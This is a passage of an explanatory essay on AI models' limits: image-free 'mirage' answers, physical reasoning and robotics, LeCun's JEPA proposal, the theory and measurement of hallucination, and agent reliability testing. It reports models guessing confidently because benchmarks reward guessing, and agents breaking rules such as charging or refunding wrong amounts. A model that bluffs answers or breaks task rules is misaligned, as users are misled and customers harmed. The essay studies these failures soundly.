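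Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models could answer without its image. On MicroVQA, a test of microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions remained. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.8% on the full set to 23.2% on the remainder, and GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Because the filter removes questions whose wording leads to the right answer and keeps those whose wording leads to a wrong one, a model that still relies on the wording will do badly. The full benchmark therefore overstates what the models get from images, and the filtered one probably understates it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 81.0% to 72.8%, so it was clearly using the images on that test.

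Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that models rely on a question's wording because training rewards the right answer however the model reaches it, and the wording is often the shortest route. They do not claim that models never use images. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most kinds of question than when they didn't mention the missing image. The usual check on a benchmark, asking a model to guess without the picture, can therefore miss many of the questions that don't need one.

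It is harder to tell whether a model is using an image that it does have. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is absent. It treats the comparison as indirect evidence, because the output alone doesn't show where an answer came from. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses famous optical illusions instead. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. When the drawings were altered so that the textbook answer was wrong, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell sharply. GPT-5 and Gemini gave the textbook answer even when the picture contained only arrowheads. Larger models did worse on at least one illusion, which involved circles. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.96 and larger Claude models scored between 0 and 0.29, presumably because the larger models had learned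 the textbook answer better.

But a model that fails to use an image may still be able to. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), researchers swapped the picture after a model had answered a question about it. Openly available models that began to check their own work partway through an answer generally missed the change, and one kept describing bar lengths from the earlier chart. When the request to check came in a new message, the models mostly recovered. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which the researchers could test only in this second way, scored 86.1%, compared with its normal 88.5%. A better harness might therefore fix part of the problem by prompting the model at the right moment. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart scans eliminated mirages by comparing its answers with those it would give without the scan, even though every model inside it produced them.

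### Space and time in video

A robot needs more information than a single picture contains. To decide whether it has put a blue pen into a black holder, it may have to combine a view from above with one from its wrist camera, in which its hand hides the pen. To know when to stop pouring coffee, it has to follow a change over time.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes more recent tests by Google. In one, the model watches a video of a job and places each frame in one of five stages, from just begun to nearly complete. It was right 57.4% of the time, which Hansen and Xu say beats competing models. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the stages were equally common. In another test, the model had to find the moment when an event happens. It was right 91.3% of the time and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. So it is much better at spotting a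 distinct event than at judging how far along a job is, though an error of a second can still be too long when a cup is about to overflow. Google gives no human scores for these tasks, so it is difficult to say how much room for improvement remains.

The Video-MMMU benchmark has a human baseline, but it tests what viewers learn from educational videos more than how they reason about space. On the leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduces, people score 74.4% and the best model scores 66%. People's scores rose by 33.1 percentage points after they watched the videos, compared with 15.6 for GPT-4o, the model that gained most. About a third of the models did worse after the video. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may well have narrowed since. Asadi and colleagues also found that newer models could answer many of the benchmark's questions without the video.

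### Predicting what happens next

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) use the term embodied reasoning for reasoning that depends on interacting with an environment, including predicting how objects will move. They report a common explanation for why LLMs lack some basic cognitive skills, which is that people develop these skills by acting in the world and observing the results, while a model learns passively from text. The explanation is plausible, but it concerns the cause of the failures and doesn't measure how severe they are.

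Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from models that generate video, which have to show what happens next, such as a cork floating in water. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study in which Google DeepMind researchers generated more than 18,000 videos by giving one such model, Veo 3, a starting image and an instruction. The tasks included buoyancy, collisions between solid objects and finding a way through a maze, and the model hadn't been specifically trained for any of them. Veo 3 could do many of the tasks to some extent, and it beat its predecessor, Veo 2, on every task the researchers scored numerically. Specialized systems still did better on most individual tasks.

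A generated video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. VBench-2.0 scores videos on physics and common sense, but also on how convincing the people in them are and how closely they follow instructions. Veo 3 had the highest total score in early 2026, at 66.7%, but that total doesn't measure physical accuracy alone. A model can also predict motion accurately for the wrong reasons. In the experiment on planetary orbits, near-perfect predictions did not reflect Newton's law. A realistic video of a girder holding therefore gives an engineer little evidence that the real girder will hold.

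### Robots at home and in the laboratory

Robots provide a tougher test because a wrong prediction can cause a physical mistake, such as dropping a cup. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements.

Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap reflects harder tasks as well as messier surroundings. Clearing a table, for example, takes dozens of correct actions in a row. A robot that got each step right 90% of the time would complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time, if its errors were independent and it never recovered from one.

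Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives scores for how far a robot got through its tasks, with 1 meaning that it completed all of them. The model scored 0.83 on tasks like those in its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.70 on new tasks, and 0.54 when it had to make new kinds of movement. Changes in appearance hardly lowered the score, so at least in these tests the weak point was movement rather than vision.

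Its successor shows a similar pattern. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes two models that work together. Gemini Robotics ER 2 monitors the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model turns each step into movements. Together they can do jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's summary of DeepMind's own chart, a robot with a simple two-fingered gripper succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions. A robot with a five-fingered hand succeeded only 40% of the time at sealing a ziplock bag and 36% at a task that involved screwing something in, which requires the hand to stay aligned while applying force. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster and have not reached human dexterity.

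These failures support the critics' claim that physical skill lags far behind skill with language. They are weaker evidence that LLMs don't understand the physical world, because a person in thick gloves would also struggle with a ziplock bag. Motors, touch sensors and the scarcity of recordings of robots at work all limit what a robot can do, whatever model controls it.

### LeCun's alternative

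LeCun's comparison of a four-year-old's visual experience with a model's training text is part of a larger proposal that machines should learn how the world works mainly by watching it. He also argues that small errors accumulate as an LLM writes, but the case for learning from video doesn't depend on that claim.

Predicting video is harder than predicting text in one important way. An LLM can give a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. Suppose that a camera films a lorry crossing a bridge beside some trees. Where the lorry will be in one second is fairly predictable, and how each leaf will flutter is not. Let x be the part of the video that a model receives and y the part that the developers have hidden. A model trained to fill in pixels produces a guess ŷ and has the loss

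loss = distance between y and ŷ

Every leaf counts towards that distance, so the model spends much of its capacity on details that it can't predict and that hardly matter.

LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA, moves the comparison. An encoder turns each part of the video into a vector that represents it, and a second network, the predictor, tries to get from one vector to the other:

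loss = distance between Enc(y) and Pred(Enc(x))

The encoder can now omit the leaves from its representation and keep the lorry, since only what it keeps has to be predictable. But an encoder could also reach a loss of zero by producing the same vector for every video. Developers have to prevent this, for example by computing Enc(y) with a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder, so that the two can't easily converge on a constant output.

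A system that predicts representations could also plan by estimating the result of each possible action and choosing the one that leads closest to its goal, without trying them all in reality. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version for video, learned to move unfamiliar objects on command. This is evidence that the approach works outside a simulation, but Transformer notes that this kind of planning remains limited to fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun has since launched AMI Labs, which aims to build models that predict the effects of actions more generally, eventually including decisions such as how to enter a new market.

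Data is the strongest part of LeCun's case. The Transformer article's writer learned to drive with about 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and still sometimes drive in circles. Waymo's software learns from driving and not just from text, so its need for this much data shows that experience of the physical world is not enough to make a machine learn as a person does. LeCun would say that the machine also needs the right objective, but nobody has yet demonstrated this at scale.

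### Language models with cameras

Defenders of LLMs reply that multimodal models are already acquiring what LeCun says they lack. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model that plans for Google's newest robots is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that takes in text, images, video and sound. The jump in reading gauges, from 23% to 93%, and the rise on ClockBench also came without a switch to a JEPA-style objective. Veo 3's success with floating and colliding objects is evidence that predicting pixels can teach a model something about physics, though it doesn't show that pixels are the most efficient way to learn it.

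The reply partly supports LeCun, because these systems do well by learning from pictures, video and recordings of robots as well as text. The remaining dispute is mostly about what machines should predict from such data, rather than whether they need it. Settling it would require testing both kinds of system with the same data and the same robot. One useful measure would be how quickly each system learns. Parada reports that a smaller Gemini model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. If independent laboratories find the same, LeCun's claim that the current approach learns too slowly from experience will be harder to defend, at least for robots that start with an extensively trained model.

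## Hallucination and whether it can be avoided

The models that diagnosed patients from missing X-rays were hallucinating. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Marcus says systems like these have no principled cure for the problem, and several papers claim to prove that no model can avoid it. Whether they are right depends partly on how they define hallucination.

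### What counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. All three got the title and the year wrong, and two named Harvard or MIT as his university instead of Carnegie Mellon.

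Hallucinations are errors that look plausible. A reader can see that a misspelt word or a garbled sentence is wrong, but nothing about a false date such as "15 June" looks suspicious. The boundary between hallucinations and other errors isn't sharp. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. They class this as a hallucination, though many people would call it a miscount.

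A model can also contradict a document the user supplied. Researchers often call this an intrinsic hallucination, and use "extrinsic" for a statement that contradicts the training data or the outside world. Being faithful to a document is different from being correct. If an inspection report wrongly gives a bridge's load limit as forty tonnes, and a model's summary gives the true limit of twenty-five, the summary is correct but unfaithful to the report. A faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

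Deceiving someone means making a false statement, despite having information that it is false, in order to mislead them. Three different birthdays in three attempts look like guesses. Better evidence of deception would be a model that gives the right date in most settings but a wrong one whenever doing so helps it reach some goal.

Theorists often use much broader definitions of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework that Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2024, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A theorem about hallucination in this sense doesn't automatically apply to plausible falsehoods.

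### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their main idea is that generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and are true, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A pretrained model can take this test without further training. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that

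generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold 1/|E| as the gap between how often training text has a probability above that threshold and how often the model's own output does.

The proof adds up the test's two kinds of mistake. An error that the test labels valid has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as a random draw from all errors would. A true statement that the test labels invalid has a probability at or below the threshold. If much of the training text falls below the threshold, much of a calibrated model's output must too. When valid statements are few compared with errors, their low probabilities add up to little, so most of the output below the threshold consists of errors.

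In the version with questions, the middle term depends on the number of valid and wrong responses to each question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements must therefore give wrong birthdays at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

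Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples, which leaves a floor of 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the floor can't be much higher than that.

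The theory predicts that models will do worst on obscure facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports this pattern in GPT-4, now an old model, whose factual precision was above 90% for very popular people and below 40% for people whose Wikipedia pages hardly anyone reads. Errors in real training data make matters worse, since 2% to 3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false.

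The floor applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, yet it has no more contact with the physical world than an LLM has, so a lack of grounding alone can't make hallucination unavoidable, contrary to what some writers who stress grounding claim. But the program is of little use outside its database. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

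Some errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, have nothing to do with rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 processes DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive each letter separately. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one D. This extra reasoning was enough, though more training documents about spelling might also have helped.

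### Tests that reward guessing

If hallucination is inevitable only for base models, later training should be able to remove much of it. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for expressing uncertainty, but may still score such a response below one with minor hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) makes the same case.

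Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably. The first abstains on the other 40, and the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second scores 70 and the first scores 60, so a developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the second, even though it hallucinated 30 answers and the first hallucinated none.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and put it in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score

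p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. The table shows that score for three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
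| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model that guessed would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the one that abstained would still score 60. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if dozens of better-known tests kept rewarding guesses. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but they don't train a model under the new rule, so they can't say how much hallucination it would remove. People who rate answers also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

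### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

A different group of papers uses the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is permanent. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat the truth as a function f that gives one correct answer to every possible input, and count any departure from f as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

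1. Every model is a program, so one can put all the models in a list: h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. One can also list every possible input: s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define f so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from the answer h₀ gives, the correct answer to s₁ differs from the answer h₁ gives, and so on down the list.
4. Every model is then wrong about at least one input.

A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. If the correct answer to each input differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, then h₅ is wrong about s₅ and every input after it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* presents the same two results, but a slip in its printed proof of the second means that it shows only one failure per model. The proof picks the model to contradict with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k. The construction by Xu and colleagues does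 give infinitely many failures.

Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but step 3 defines the truth from the models' own answers so that it contradicts them. Real facts, such as the load limit of the Forth Bridge, don't depend on what any model outputs. They extend the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it. But they have proved only that for each model, some possible set of truths would contradict its answers, which leaves open whether the actual truths do.

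They also list specific tasks that current LLMs must fail on. One is to write out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, but nobody asks for them and no person could write them out either. Another task, closer to ordinary work, is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a target, as when a haulier wants to load a lorry to exactly its limit. No known method is fast for every large case, but a haulier's list is usually short, and a model that can run code can use a program to solve the problem.

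*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds an argument from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gets every case right. A model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes on this task, because if there were only finitely many, a lookup table could correct them all and produce the procedure Turing ruled out. The paper gives "Will this loop terminate?" as an example of such a question that people naturally ask. But people ask it about particular loops, and some of these, such as a loop that counts to ten, are easy to judge. Turing's proof doesn't imply that a model will be wrong about the loops in a typical programmer's code.

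The halting argument also lets the model answer only yes or no. If the model could also say "I don't know", it could run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if the program stops, and otherwise abstain. It would leave many questions unanswered but would never give a wrong answer.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) rules out refusal as a way to avoid hallucination by counting it as a failure. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. Any sentence the model produces is one it can generate, so it fails whether it answers or refuses. This limits which tasks a model can complete, but a model that declines an impossible request has not stated a falsehood. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They reply that a useful model must answer some questions outside its training data, and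 will then be wrong in some formal world, again one constructed to contradict it.

Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about all computable models does not apply to a model that can use a database or a search engine, because such a model learns about f from something other than training examples. A fixed database wouldn't be enough to avoid the theorem completely, since a model and a fixed database together are a larger program, and one could construct an f to defeat that too. The model needs a source that carries information about the truth itself, such as a bridge register that someone updates after each inspection.

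A more realistic limit in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* is that a model of finite size can't memorize an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. The model will therefore lack some facts, but it could still answer "I don't know" when asked about them.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proofs but deny that they matter in practice. They argue that a set can be infinite and still have almost no probability. If you toss a coin until it comes up heads, there are infinitely many ways for this to take more than 20 tosses, but the chance that any of them happens is less than one in a million. Similarly, a model could be wrong about infinitely many inputs that almost never come up.

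The diagonal proofs behind the claim that hallucination is permanent count the inputs on which a model fails, but they do not account for how often people type those inputs. They are therefore compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can in principle reach such a rate, whatever the true answers are. Their method is a "rote memorizer", which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, it has stored nearly every question people ask. But the amount needed grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷¹ possible strings of 50 characters. The proof also assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

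Suzuki and colleagues don't propose building this. They also show that no method can work with much less data in the worst case without assumptions about the structure of language. Their theorem therefore refutes the claim that diagonalization explains the errors people see in chatbots, but it gives no reason to expect those errors to become rare. Real models learn patterns instead of memorizing every question, and only measurement can show how well that works.

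### How often current models hallucinate

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its creators, Jackson, Keating and colleagues, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the original version had 6,000 questions in 42 categories, including 700 on medicine and 400 on engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three main results for each model:

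- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
- net score = correct answers − wrong answers, per 100 questions

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. Suppose one model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and abstains on 1. Its hallucination rate is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Another model gets 20 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 72. Its rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%, although it gave twice as many wrong answers. The rate measures how a model responds when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often its users see a falsehood.

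Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published ones, with some rounding.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Partial or not attempted | about 10 | about 37 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
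| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% therefore means it is wrong on about 22% of the questions. That is still more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose for a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, Fable 5.1's score would fall to about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon's to about 45, though models might abstain more if their instructions stated the penalty.

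Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it can't have been wrong on more than about 4% of all the questions. A model could also get a low rate by refusing to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

These results are much better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, according to *AA-Omniscience*. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which means about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5. By April 2026, the highest accuracy listed by Artificial Analysis was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. The later figures of 68% and 4% come from the revised question set, on which most models score lower, so the change of questions doesn't explain the improvement.

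The model with the most correct answers is not always the most reliable. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its peers, but also gave more wrong ones and less often said it didn't know. Optimizing for accuracy alone would likely produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the developers did so.

The rates are far lower on everyday questions. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports figures from OpenAI's system card, its report on the model's tests at release. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which newer models have since replaced, made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures were 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and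 1.1% and 7.3% for the earlier GPT-5 Thinking. Both rates therefore rose before they fell, and the share of responses with a major error dropped by about a fifth from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which is less than the 40% in the article's title.

A model's error rate can look very different when measured per claim and per response. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with seven claims contains an error about 5% of the time, and a report with fifty claims does about a third of the time. In practice errors probably cluster, because a model that mixes up two people will get several details wrong at once. Fewer reports would then contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them.

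### Looking up, abstaining and checking

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the model can read a fact rather than recall it. This helps most with facts that were rare in the training data or have changed since. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that in fast-moving fields, more than half of what a model has learned can be out of date within six months.

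Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but say that it does not eliminate them. When the search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards a guess, and search would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 count letters. Search can also introduce errors. It may return the register entry for another bridge of the same name, or the model may misreport the right entry.

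Abstention training changes when a model answers, but not necessarily how much it knows. It can use information already in the model, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is right. They also reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Later training can therefore destroy useful information about uncertainty, which developers need to preserve if they want a model to abstain at the right moments.

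The AA-Omniscience results give some idea of how much abstaining can reduce false answers. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on about 7% of the questions it answered either rightly or wrongly, compared with about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1. Grok 4 had the same accuracy as GPT-5 but gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Because these comparisons are between different models, they don't isolate the effect of any one training method, but they do show that a model can make far fewer false statements without answering more questions correctly. However, Gemini 4 Carbon gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions, including some that it might have got right.

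One form of self-checking is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. If DeepSeek-V3 had picked Kalai's birthday at random from 365 dates, the chance of three matching answers would have been about 1 in 133,000, so disagreement is a good sign that a model is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence of truth, because a model that learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time. Xu and colleagues prove that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking itself, but the proof again concerns a truth constructed to make the model fail.

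Even a check that works, such as the one that eliminated mirages in the heart-scan system, only detects unsupported answers. The model still has to abstain or look up the correct answer.

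## Reliability where a mistake can do harm

An average error rate leaves out much of what an engineer or doctor needs to know before relying on a model, including whether its errors are predictable. Suppose two models each misread 5% of inspection photographs. The first fails on photographs of wet steel, so an inspector can send those to a colleague. The second fails on a different 5% each time it runs, with no warning, so the inspector can't know which photographs to send.

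### Four parts of reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition is hard to apply to agents, models that carry out tasks through tools. The definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of tasks and a fixed range of conditions. But an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, and it can come across web pages its developers never foresaw.

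They therefore measure four properties that recur in the standards for aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries:

- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or a database changes its format.
- Predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: when it does fail, the damage is limited.

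For a task that an agent attempts several times, succeeding in a share p of the attempts,

consistency = (2p − 1)²

This measure of consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time is perfectly consistent. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task will solve about 99 of the 100 at least once in five attempts, but only about 8 all five times.

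Predictability requires more than calibration. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a task it completes than about one it fails.

To measure safety, they multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations. They leave the result out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic damage by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

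### Fifteen models, five attempts each

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

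Most agents handled broken tools and new formats well. Rewording a request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a completely different search. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke the fewest rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An LLM judged these violations, so the counts include its mistakes.

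The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have produced only small gains in reliability, and in one caption they call this an industry-wide plateau. The scores support a milder description. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the lowest reliability score is only 0.31 short of perfect, and the highest is 0.13 short, less than half that gap. The overall score also averages in robustness, on which even the least accurate agent scored 0.92. Predictability differs much more, from 0.43 for that agent to 0.84 for the most reliable one.

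GAIA provides better evidence of a stall. Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on this benchmark, though the comparison covers only one step between generations. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 also shows how much reliability depends on the task, with a consistency of 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other.

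A high consistency score can also be a bad sign. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, above GPT-5.5's 0.71, because it failed so many tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, which some defenders of scaling would give as a reason not to measure reliability separately, but they note that current agents are far from perfect.

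### Failure rates in safety engineering

Safety engineers set limits on failure rates according to the damage a failure could do. In aviation, the target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some systems, such as a valve that shuts off a gas line, act only in an emergency, and the standard limits how often they may fail when needed. Others, such as a controller that keeps a machine below a safe speed, work continuously, and the standard limits their failures per hour.

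| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of the SIL 4 range for emergency systems.

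Proving such a low rate by testing takes an enormous number of trials. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough flawless trials that a system with a rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

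Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 flawless trials, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of flawless operation, or about 340,000 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

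By the same calculation, an agent that never failed any of the 26 τ-bench tasks would have shown only that it fails on fewer than about 11% of such tasks. Repeating each task five times wouldn't help much, because five attempts at one booking provide little evidence about a different booking. The tests must also resemble the situations in which people will use the system, and each new version of the model needs new tests. Developers replace their models every few months, so there is little time to gather the evidence.

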